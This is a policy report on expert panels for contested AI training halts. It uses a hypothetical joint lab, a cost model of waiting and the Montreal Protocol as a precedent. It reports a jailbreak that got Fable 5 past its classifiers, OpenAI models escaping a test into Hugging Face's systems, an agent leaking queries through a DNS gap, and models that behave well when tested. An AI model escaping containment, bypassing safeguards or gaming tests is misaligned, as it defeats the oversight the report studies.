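# Standing and ad hoc expert panels for ruling quickly on contested AI safety halts

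## What is a contested halt, and what would a panel decide?

A frontier AI laboratory trains some of the most capable AI models that can be built. Most leading laboratories are private companies, but several states could pool their money and computers to own and govern one together under an agreement. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and staff save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, which they can test or use to resume the run later. The laboratory would need a way to stop training if a test found something alarming, so the agreement might let a member state order a halt, which stops the run on safety grounds until someone with the authority lifts it.

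A halt is contested when at least one other member disputes its factual basis. Someone with technical knowledge then has to judge quickly whether the safety concern is valid, because every day of stopped training costs money. Governments have given this kind of job to expert panels in other fields. Some panels are permanent, like the assessment panels that serve the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Others are formed for a single case, like the experts who advise in World Trade Organization disputes. Nobody has yet set up either kind to rule on AI halts, although some draft AI treaties include powers to pause training.

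### States A and B

A hypothetical joint lab has five members. In the ninth week of a training run, staff test whether a checkpoint can break into a simulated company network, sealed off from the internet, without help. The previous checkpoint failed all twenty attempts, but this one succeeds in six of twenty. State A reads the result as the arrival of a dangerous skill and orders a halt, which makes A the halting state. State B's engineers go through the logs and object that the test was faulty, because whoever built the simulated network left an administrator's password in a file that the model could open. B argues that the six successes are therefore very weak evidence of skill at breaking in and wants the run restarted the next day, while A wants it stopped until someone has investigated properly.

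Part of this dispute is about whether the danger has been shown, which is a question of fact. It breaks down into smaller questions that an engineer can work on. Was the password in the file? Did the model use it in the six successful attempts? If staff remove it and run the test again, how often does the model still get in? Could models already on sale do the same? To answer these questions, reviewers need model evidence, meaning the checkpoints, training data, logs, test results and staff testimony that bear on whether the danger is real.

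Whether the agreement allowed the halt is a separate, legal question. The agreement might let one member act alone on a single test, or it might require A to warn the others first. Knowing how neural networks train doesn't help interpret such a clause, and the legal and factual answers can differ. If the agreement permits a halt on reasonable suspicion, A acted lawfully even if the test turns out to be worthless. A could also be right about the danger but have broken the rules in acting on it.

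A contested halt also raises the political question of whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose that with the password gone, the model succeeds in two attempts out of twenty. Experts can report that result and say how far to trust it, but they have no special standing to say whether two is too many. A member whose hospitals run on old, badly defended software may reasonably fear that result more than a member with strong cyber defences, and the two governments have to settle that difference between them.

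The panel should therefore decide only the factual question, but judging whether a risk has been "shown" can take it beyond the facts. If the agreement refers only to a "serious risk", the experts must decide how much risk is serious, which is a political choice even if it looks like a measurement. If the agreement instead states a success rate on a network with no stray passwords, they can run the test and report the result. After a few days of work, the experts may well be unable to tell whether the risk has been shown. The agreement must set out beforehand whether the halt then stands or lapses, because experts who had to choose that rule during a dispute would be deciding the case.

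Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, similarly separates the technical means of stopping an AI system already in use from the authority to stop it, the evidence that justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. He also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. A and B would face the last of these gaps, since they disagree about the restart.

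### Who would rule, and with what force

A standing panel is a review body whose members, staff and rules are in place before any dispute arises. An ad hoc panel is a group of experts chosen for one dispute and dissolved after it. A roster, which falls between the two, is a list of experts approved in advance, from which someone draws a panel for each case. A roster removes the need to search for names, but does not by itself save the time needed to find out who is free this week, who has worked for state B's largest AI company, and who may lawfully see the joint lab's secrets.

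Whichever form the members choose, they must also decide whether rulings are advisory or binding. After an advisory ruling, the members still make up their own minds about the halt. If rulings are binding, the members promise in advance to act on the panel's finding. For example, if the panel concludes that the password explains the six successes, the halt ends even if A still disagrees.

Binding rulings are formally stronger, but a government that knows it must obey has every reason to fight over each name on the panel and each word of the question, which takes days. It may also refuse to comply in the end, especially if the computers are on its territory. Advisory rulings are easier to start but also easier to ignore, although A would then have to defend the halt to the other members with an expert finding against it. Members who want speed without relying entirely on a hurried answer could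 ask for a provisional ruling, a quick finding on a narrow question that a fuller review can later revise. "Did the password cause the successes?" is narrow enough for a provisional ruling, but "Is this model safe?" is too broad.

Under any of these arrangements, the panel checks and others decide. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and argues that different parties now hold them, with no structure connecting them. According to the paper, independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. It asks every laboratory who outside it checks its decisions, and what those people can do when they disagree. The question is more pressing for a joint lab, because the outsiders may disagree with a government.

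### The stages of a ruling

A panel's speed is easier to estimate if the time it needs to rule is divided into stages, because different things delay each stage.

| Stage | In the case of A and B | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Seating reviewers | Members settle who will judge and check the candidates for ties to A or B | Vetoes, conflicts of interest, experts who are busy |
| Opening access | The joint lab gives reviewers the checkpoint, the logs and the simulated network | Security clearances, secrecy rules, reluctant staff |
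| Testing | Reviewers trace the six successes, remove the password and repeat the attempts | Results that vary between runs, the need for follow-up tests |
| Deliberating | Reviewers compare their readings and agree on an answer, or record that they differ | A vague question, a split panel |
| Reporting | Reviewers write a finding that five governments can use | Removal of secrets, comments from members on a draft |

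The first two rows make up the set-up time, which runs from the challenge to a halt until reviewers are seated and can see the evidence. A standing panel should be faster here, since it can do most of that work between disputes. Its advantage shrinks once testing begins, because repeating an attempted break-in takes a permanent reviewer as long as a newcomer, though a reviewer who already knows the joint lab's tools will waste less time.

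Seating reviewers early does not guarantee them access either. A panel with permanent members but no right to load a checkpoint would still have to wait at the second stage.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

In June 2026, a real dispute over stopping an AI model began and ended without a neutral reviewer. It differs from the case of A and B in two major ways. The order stopped deployment (customers' use of a finished model) but not training, and one government imposed it on one company, with no fellow members entitled to object. The factual disagreement was still similar to the one between A and B.

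Anthropic, a US AI company, released two versions of one model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work, with fewer safeguards. Fable 5 went to the public behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the method led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

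*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June and spoke to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026). Axios's source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that day trying to get the company to pull the model.

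Shortly after 5 p.m. a letter arrived from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get an export licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The company could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it cut off everyone that evening. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that legal commentators saw this as the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running AI model. Earlier controls had covered shipments of chips and transfers of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

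Officials described the danger in several ways. A White House official told Cai and Haslett (2026), in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reported that the workaround opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, which would make it serious. Another official told Axios that no other company's model posed a comparable threat, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. A person familiar with the matter gave Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, a further reason, the suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson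 replied that the White House had never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

Officials complained at least as much about the company's attitude, which they called reckless and unserious. People close to Anthropic denied that it had ever refused to fix anything. Testing a model cannot settle that dispute. A panel also could not have started from "national security", the reason the company was given. Someone would first have had to choose which claim to review: that the bypass unlocked everything, that it unlocked something no rival model offered, or that the wrong people already had access. Each claim calls for different evidence. For the claim about China, reviewers would have needed access records and intelligence reports, and would have learned little from the model itself.

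Anthropic's objection was easier to test. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, Anthropic wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable models, had found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit.

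This is the comparison that state B requires. If eight other models can do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, that is good evidence that their report did not show a danger specific to Fable 5. But the comparison does not settle whether pushing the same method further could have reached the abilities that the classifiers were guarding. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* raised this concern, arguing that if people could easily jailbreak the safeguards, Fable 5 might carry risks large enough to prompt government intervention in any other technology. Anthropic answered that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos. A neutral reviewer would have focused on this disagreement.

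Everyone who examined the evidence had a tie to one side. The National Security Agency belongs to the government that gave the order. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a former Microsoft security expert, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the official response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Fortune (2026) reported that she had reviewed it at Anthropic's request. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing AI models, tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose head had signed the order.

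CAISI's role in the order itself is unclear. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. Asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he said another part of the department was responsible for that assessment, and named CAISI. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and said they were not required to.

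In a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick twelve questions that mixed fact, law and policy in the same way. They asked about his legal authority, which a scholar interviewed by Herrera and Nolan had described as "on very shaky legal ground". They also asked which technical evaluations the order was based on, who had prepared them, and whether unrestricted models had the same capability. Finally, they asked what criteria would govern a return to service and who would decide. A panel of engineers could have handled the technical questions and left the others to courts and politicians.

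The dispute ended by negotiation. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but by 16 June those talks had ended without a deal. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 go back to a list of approved US organisations, which *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put at over 100 companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to the risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business). He kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to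 Reuters (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). The new classifier let both sides stop arguing without anyone ruling on whether the original concern had been sound.

Little of the 18 days seems to have been spent on the narrow factual question. In its statement on the first night, Anthropic had already reported checking the capability in Amazon's findings against other models, including GPT-5.5. Its staff had the model, a copy of the report and years of practice with such tests. An outside panel formed that evening would have started with none of these. It would be at an even greater disadvantage with a half-trained checkpoint, because Amazon could test Fable 5 only once it was on the market, and outsiders can't test a checkpoint until they are given access.

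## What does each day of waiting cost?

Stopping a training run destroys very little. The run that A halted was in its ninth week, and the latest checkpoint preserves almost all of that training. The members mainly lose time, because the finished model will arrive later and expensive computers may stand idle until the dispute ends. The value of that time determines how long they can reasonably wait for a panel, and it depends heavily on what else the computers can do.

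### How a run stops and restarts

At each step of training, the computers adjust the model's weights slightly. A checkpoint saves those weights and whatever else the next step needs, such as the running averages that guide the adjustments and the current place in the training data. To stop cleanly, staff let the current step finish, save a checkpoint and release the chips. To restart, they load the checkpoint and continue from the next step.

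If staff have to stop without saving, they lose only the work done since the last checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints and computing worth $20 million a day, the loss is less than $1 million. After nine weeks at that rate, the last checkpoint would preserve nearly all of about $1.26 billion worth of computing.

Much of the later training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. A model that is running code can do damage in the middle of a task, so staff need to cut off its output fast. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that does this within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, and that also stops the output if the system fails. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the cut-off works in the software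 that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a stop function. Stopping a job this way loses its unfinished attempts but leaves the weights unchanged.

The joint lab should also copy the logs and test files before anyone gives the chips to another job. B's argument depends on the password file, which nobody can check if the next job overwrites the simulated network.

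### The price of an idle day

AI companies rarely publish the cost or length of a single training run, so outsiders have to estimate from company totals. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI gave investors a compute target of $600 billion in February and a figure of $856 billion in July. The projections run through 2030, according to Shilov (2026), *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. If the $856 billion covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, it averages about $470 million a day. That pays for all of the company's computing, including ChatGPT, and the share used by any one training run is unknown.

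The joint lab could instead count its own chips. As a made-up example, suppose the run uses 250,000 chips, each costing $80 a day in hardware, power and staff. The run then uses $20 million of computing a day, about 4% of OpenAI's projected average. That seems plausible for one large run, though a leading company's biggest run could well take a larger share.

If the chips do nothing during the halt, the idle cost is the full $20 million a day, because the lab has already paid for most of what goes unused. But the chips could train smaller models, process data or run safety tests instead. If that work is worth three quarters as much as the halted training, the idle cost falls to $5 million a day. Work the lab had planned for later counts almost in full, since doing it now frees the chips afterwards, but work staff invent to keep the chips busy counts for much less.

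The reason for a halt affects what other work the chips can do in the meantime. If A fears only that one checkpoint has become good at breaking into networks, other models can train on the same chips that afternoon. If a model has escaped its test environment, the computers are suspect and similar jobs may have to stop too. OpenAI faced this in July 2026, when its models escaped during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company cut off frontier models in its research clusters for every run that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then examined the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume.

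OpenAI did put some of its capacity to other uses. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi that "We've shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems. The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026) mentions a 59% cut to one class of chip allocation after the July breach. Because that figure covers only one class, it doesn't show how much of OpenAI's total capacity was moved to other uses or stood idle.

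Other work during a halt can't make up for finishing a model late, which may lose a company sales and some of its lead over rivals. When OpenAI announced its first pause in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since described pausing its most capable models as a competitive disadvantage. A joint lab with no customers has less revenue to lose, but its members may have founded it to keep up with a rival. In that case, they would have to add a sum for lateness to both the $20 million and the $5 million, and A and B probably wouldn't agree on how much.

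### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's two pauses are closer to a halt at a joint lab than the Fable 5 dispute was, because they stopped training. But OpenAI imposed them on itself, so nobody contested them. The company later described its current controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026.

The August slowdown was prompted by the Hugging Face break-in and by early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in OpenAI's safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*. A model at that level needs strong safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused RL training aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold. Many research jobs involving Astra or cyber skills also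 had to wait until they met a stricter security standard. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

On 20 September, during a training exercise that involved searching for information, an agent (a model that works through a task with tools) sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address lookup system. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. Most of that time passed after the person had started checking, so a faster shutdown switch alone might not have helped much.

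OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It also suspended their use with tools, while ChatGPT and the paid service for developers kept running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company also said it expected to pause again. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that training was running again, without internet access. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the same day, OpenAI explains that it had used its strongest models to look for ways out.

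OpenAI did not restart the run in which the escape happened. 北京商报 reports that the company chose to begin a new one with more alignment training, even though the old run's scoring already penalised such escapes. The company did give up finished work, but it did so because of what it had found, not because of the wait, so a quicker decision would only have let the new run start sooner.

OpenAI's own people decided when to resume. After the July incident they cleared jobs individually, and in August they moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environment first. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions, but no outsider has a vote. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to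 produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. A joint lab that kept this documentation up to date could give it to reviewers on the first day of a dispute.

A joint lab could also borrow OpenAI's rule for what to do when nobody is sure whether an alert is real. In August the company announced that its most urgent alerts would page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

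OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but gave no sum. The published figures cover other expenses. Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Monitoring now adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers, a continuing expense that is largely unrelated to the length of a pause. At the joint lab's invented rates, an eleven-day pause like the one in September would cost $220 million if the chips sat idle, or $55 million if they were reused well.

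At those rates, the computing for the whole investigation cost less than one idle day. The joint lab should therefore give its reviewers as many chips as they can use, even if that leaves fewer for other work.

### How long to test, and how long to wait for reviewers

An example with invented figures shows the trade-off between waiting and restarting. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the danger A fears is real, and that restarting would then cost $10 billion. Restarting at once has an expected loss of $500 million (5% of $10 billion). Each idle day costs $20 million.

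Testing reduces the risk gradually. After t days, the probability that reviewers have missed a real danger is e^(-t/5), where e is about 2.718. They would miss it 82% of the time after one day, 37% after five and 14% after ten. The expected cost of testing for t days and then acting on the result is, in millions of dollars:

20t + 500e^(-t/5)

The first term is the price of waiting and the second is the risk that remains.

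| Days of testing | Idle cost ($ million) | Remaining expected loss ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 3 | 60 | 274 | 334 |
| 8 | 160 | 101 | 261 |
| 15 | 300 | 25 | 325 |

Testing should continue until another day would cost more than it saves. The remaining loss shrinks at a rate of one fifth of its current size per day, so after t days testing saves 100e^(-t/5) million dollars a day. This equals the idle cost of $20 million a day when e^(-t/5) = 1/5, so t = 5 ln 5, or about 8 days. The total cost is then $261 million.

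The calculation so far assumes that the reviewers start work immediately. Each day of set-up adds $20 million to the cost of review and produces no new information. If set-up takes s days, review costs 261 + 20s million dollars, compared with 500 million for restarting at once. Review is therefore the better choice only if set-up takes less than about 12 days.

Waiting is much less expensive if the chips can be used for other work. If the idle cost is $5 million a day, the best testing time satisfies 100e^(-t/5) = 5, so t = 5 ln 20, or about 15 days. Idle time during testing then costs $75 million, and the remaining risk is $25 million. Review saves $400 million before counting set-up, enough to pay for 80 days of waiting at the lower rate. Members worried about a slow panel might gain more by lining up other work for the chips than by appointing the panel faster.

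The results are also sensitive to the other inputs. Each row below makes one change to the original example.

| Change | Best testing time (days) | Longest worthwhile set-up time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12 |
| Idle cost falls to $5 million a day | 15 | 80 |
| Idle cost rises to $40 million a day | 5 | 3 |
| Probability of danger is 2% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Probability of danger is 10% | 11.5 | 33.5 |
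| Testing is half as fast | 9 | 6 |

A could easily hold the view in the 10% row and B the view in the 2% row. A would then wait a month for reviewers, while B would want them at work within a day and a half. At 1%, even the first day of testing would save no more than it cost, so B would restart without testing. They can't ask the panel to settle this disagreement, because they need the answer before the panel has tested anything. The agreement therefore has to limit set-up time before either of them knows which side it will be on.

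That limit should run from the day of the challenge. Suppose the secretariat reports that the panel is ten days from starting. Waiting is worthwhile, since another $200 million of idle time plus $261 million for the review is still less than $500 million. If the panel is again ten days from starting when those ten days are up, waiting is still worthwhile by the same calculation, because the money already spent can't be recovered. Members who decided afresh each time could keep waiting long after the delay had cost more than the review was worth.

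### What the example assumes

The reviewers in the example never condemn a safe run, but real reviewers sometimes would. Perez counts a stop triggered without cause as just as much a failure as a stop that nobody triggers. If reviewers wrongly condemned one safe run in ten, and the lab scrapped training worth $1 billion each time, the expected cost of a review would rise by $95 million and the longest worthwhile set-up time would fall from 12 days to about 7.

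The formula also treats each day's errors as independent, so each day of testing catches about 18% of the dangers that earlier days missed. But tests often share blind spots. A model that recognises when it is being tested, for example, might behave well in every test. If one real danger in five were invisible to every available test, the best testing time would fall to about 7 days and the limit on set-up to about 8, because more testing would not reveal those dangers.

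The five in e^(-t/5) sets how quickly tests find a danger, and it is only a guess. The figure for a real checkpoint would have to come from evidence. The example also assumes that every idle day costs the same and that the members can put a price on the loss they fear.

### Losses that nobody can price

Many people would reject the $10 billion figure. If the fear is that a model will help someone kill millions of people, or escape human control for good, no sum of money usefully represents the loss. The people who would suffer it may also live in countries that don't belong to the joint lab and gain nothing from an early restart. A large enough possible loss also outweighs the other inputs. At $1 trillion, the calculation would justify waiting more than six years for reviewers to start, which no member would accept.

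This is a good reason to distrust the limit on set-up time when the stakes are extreme. It affects the testing time less, because that grows slowly as the feared loss rises. Raising the loss a hundredfold, from $10 billion to $1 trillion, lengthens the best testing time from 8 days to about 31. Members who fear losses of very different sizes could still agree on a few weeks of testing.

Even if they don't write down a price for the feared loss, any deadline they set implies one. Suppose the agreement says that a halt lapses after 30 days of testing unless the reviewers confirm the danger. With a 5% chance of danger and an idle cost of $20 million a day, stopping at that point makes sense only if the feared loss is about $800 billion. A 14-day deadline implies about $33 billion. A member that wants no deadline because no price is high enough could never agree to a restart, since e^(-t/5) never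 reaches zero, and it is hard to see why it agreed to start the run.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines a systemic risk as one that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The definition sets separate thresholds for deaths and damage and does not convert deaths into dollars. A joint lab could likewise leave deaths out of the dollar cost of waiting and let its members vote on a deadline.

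They can't tell from the calculation whether $800 billion is the right figure, but they could see what a proposed deadline implies before they vote on it. They could also see how much the implied loss depends on the cost of idle chips. If that cost were only $5 million a day, the same 30-day deadline would imply a feared loss of about $200 billion.

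## How do the Montreal Protocol's standing panels work, and how fast are they?

At $20 million a day for idle chips, A and B could afford to wait about 12 days for reviewers to start. The Montreal Protocol has had standing panels since 1989, so its record helps show whether a permanent body could meet that limit. The treaty phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. Its members, known as parties, meet once a year to decide on deadlines, exemptions and money.

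### Three panels and five committees

The treaty requires the parties to review their controls at least every four years, using expert advice. Three panels provide that advice, according to the *Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, a guide for newcomers by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff. The Scientific Assessment Panel, with hundreds of scientists, tracks the state of the ozone layer. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how ozone loss affects health and nature. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) works out where industry can replace the controlled chemicals, with what, and at what cost.

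TEAP is the closest of the three to what A and B need, because the parties also send it specific questions between the four-yearly reviews. It has around 20 members. Five technical options committees work under it, each with about 20 members. They cover foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, medical and other chemicals, and refrigeration. If a question needs a different mix of people, TEAP can appoint a temporary task force without waiting for the parties to meet, though the parties must confirm one that lasts more than a year.

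TEAP's terms of reference limit it to technical and economic information. It does not recommend policy or judge the merits of a country's plans. Its experts can keep to that limit more easily when the parties have already written the test for them to apply, as the parties have for methyl bromide.

### Canada's strawberry plants

Methyl bromide is a highly toxic gas that growers put into soil to kill pests before planting. Developed countries had to end most uses in 2005 and developing countries in 2015, but a country can ask for a yearly exemption for a "critical" use. Under the parties' *Decision IX/6*, that country must itself determine that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and that growers have no workable alternative. The methyl bromide committee then checks the request and can recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing. It can also say it is unable to assess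 the request and ask for more information.

Canada made the only request in 2024, for 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide to use the following year at a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. The provincial government accepted only mixtures containing methyl bromide for disinfecting soil. TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) recounts the first half of the review, in which the committee put questions to Canada, met for four days in Ho Chi Minh City and recommended the full amount.

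That recommendation was interim. The committee's co-chairs presented it to the parties' working group in Montreal in July (TEAP's meeting slides, 2024), and a final version followed in August. The parties then decided at their annual meeting in Bangkok, held from 28 October to 1 November (the parties' *Critical-use exemptions* page, 2024).

| Step | Date in 2024 | Days after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
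| Deadline for requests | 24 January | 0 |
| Committee meets and agrees its interim recommendation | 11–14 March | 47–50 |
| TEAP publishes the interim recommendation | May | 98–128 |
| Working group discusses it | 8–12 July | 166–170 |
| TEAP publishes the final recommendation | August | 190–220 |
| Parties decide | 28 October–1 November | 278–282 |

Canada's right to use the gas came from the parties' *Decision XXXVI/8* (2024), which permits the 2.85 tonnes, and not from TEAP's recommendation. The decision also describes the committee's reports as "science-based, independent and robust" and adds that all parties "should strive to respect the results of that work". That wording leaves the parties free to decide otherwise, so TEAP's rulings are advisory in the terms used for A and B.

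The parties to the Montreal Protocol can allow less than a country requests. For 2023, Canada asked for 5.017 tonnes and was allowed 4.65, while South Africa asked for 20 and was allowed 19.

At the joint lab's hypothetical rate, 282 idle days would cost $5.6 billion, about eleven times the expected loss from restarting at once. No joint lab could use this timetable, but its members could borrow the sequence of an interim finding, comments and a final finding if the interim finding took effect immediately.

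### Using the gas first and facing review later

The ordinary procedure can't help a grower who discovers a new pest in March, so the parties made an exception. Under *Decision IX/7*, a country facing an emergency can notify the Secretariat and use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide. The Secretariat and TEAP assess the use afterwards against the normal criteria, and the parties consider their findings at the next annual meeting. According to the Ozone Secretariat, a paragraph of *Decision VIII/9* covers emergencies involving other ozone-depleting chemicals with "essential" uses, and a further decision lets countries transfer exemptions to each other in an emergency. The Secretariat's account doesn't give an example of a country using any of these routes or say how long the later assessment takes. The routes show how parties can authorise urgent action, but they aren't evidence that a standing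 panel can work quickly.

A stopped the run first and would justify the halt afterwards, much as the methyl bromide rule lets a country fumigate in an emergency and justify it later. The parties made this tolerable by limiting the quantity to 20 tonnes, which was about seven times Canada's request in 2024 but only 0.2% of the 9,553 tonnes they had allowed the United States for 2005. A joint lab could limit the time instead, letting any member halt a run alone for, say, a week before it needs a panel's support.

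B might instead ask for training to resume while the panel works. The Montreal rule offers little support for that. The parties could limit the harm before any review because scientists know roughly what 20 tonnes of methyl bromide does to the ozone layer, but nobody can say in advance how much harm another week of training would do if A is right.

### CFC-11 and other disputed emissions

Canada's request was small and apparently uncontroversial, so the dispute over CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, better shows how the panels handle a contested fact. Countries had agreed to stop making the gas, but air measurements showed emissions that their reports did not account for. Either the reports were wrong or old equipment was leaking much faster than expected.

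At their 2018 annual meeting, the parties asked the panels for information on the unexpected emissions (Decision XXX/3). TEAP set up a task force and published the final report in September 2019, most of a year later (TEAP, 2019). The parties asked for more information at their 2019 meeting, and a second task force report followed in May 2021.

Part of the work was to estimate how much CFC-11 the world should have been emitting. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2022), a note for the parties' working group, describes the kind of model TEAP uses. The model uses data on a chemical's past, present and projected uses in each region to estimate how much remains in equipment and how much escapes each year. Comparing the estimated emissions with measurements of the air shows how much of the emissions is unexplained, but finding the source takes further evidence.

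A similar gap has lasted longer for HFC-23, a by-product of chemical manufacturing. The Ozone Secretariat's index of decisions, *Establishment, organization, terms of reference*, lists decisions on HFC-23 at every annual meeting from 2022 to 2025. In the latest, the parties asked TEAP and the Scientific Assessment Panel to further analyze the discrepancy between reported and measured emissions, including any gaps in the data, according to the Ozone Secretariat. TEAP scheduled its report for September 2026.

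These questions are much harder than whether a password explains six break-ins. The panels needed records from many countries, some of which might have had reason to hide production, and had to allow for leaks from decades-old equipment. The joint lab's evidence would be on its own computers. The CFC-11 timetable is therefore a poor estimate of how long A and B's narrow question would take, but a broad question could take as long. If A asked a panel to explain why the model had improved so suddenly, the answer might also lead to another request.

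### Who sits on the panels

Governments nominate TEAP's members, and the annual meeting appoints them for up to four years at a time. Committee co-chairs choose the remaining committee members after consulting TEAP and the candidate's government. According to the Ozone Secretariat, members serve as individual experts and accept no instructions from governments or companies. People who currently represent a country at the treaty's meetings can't serve.

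Government employees can serve on TEAP. The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members* page publishes each member's declaration of interests. Bella Maranion, one of three co-chairs, declared in February 2025 that she worked full time for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which paid for her participation and carries out the treaty's rules in the United States. She declared that she did not help develop the government's significant positions for the treaty's meetings. Another co-chair is a consultant who often works for the agencies that implement the treaty. The third is a professor of respiratory medicine who serves on TEAP without pay and chairs a unit that tests new inhalers.

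The parties adopted the current rules on such interests in 2012, in Decision XXIV/8. Members disclose their interests every year and report any major change within 30 days. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict, and neither does a past interest that can no longer reasonably affect someone's judgement. An engineer who used to work for B's largest AI company might therefore be able to judge the halt if they had sold their shares.

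Members may withhold details of their ties for reasons such as national security or commercial confidentiality, but they must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. That rule seems sensible for refrigerants, but on an AI panel it could exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best, because they have signed secrecy agreements with the companies that build them. A joint lab might have to let such people disclose their ties in confidence to an ethics officer.

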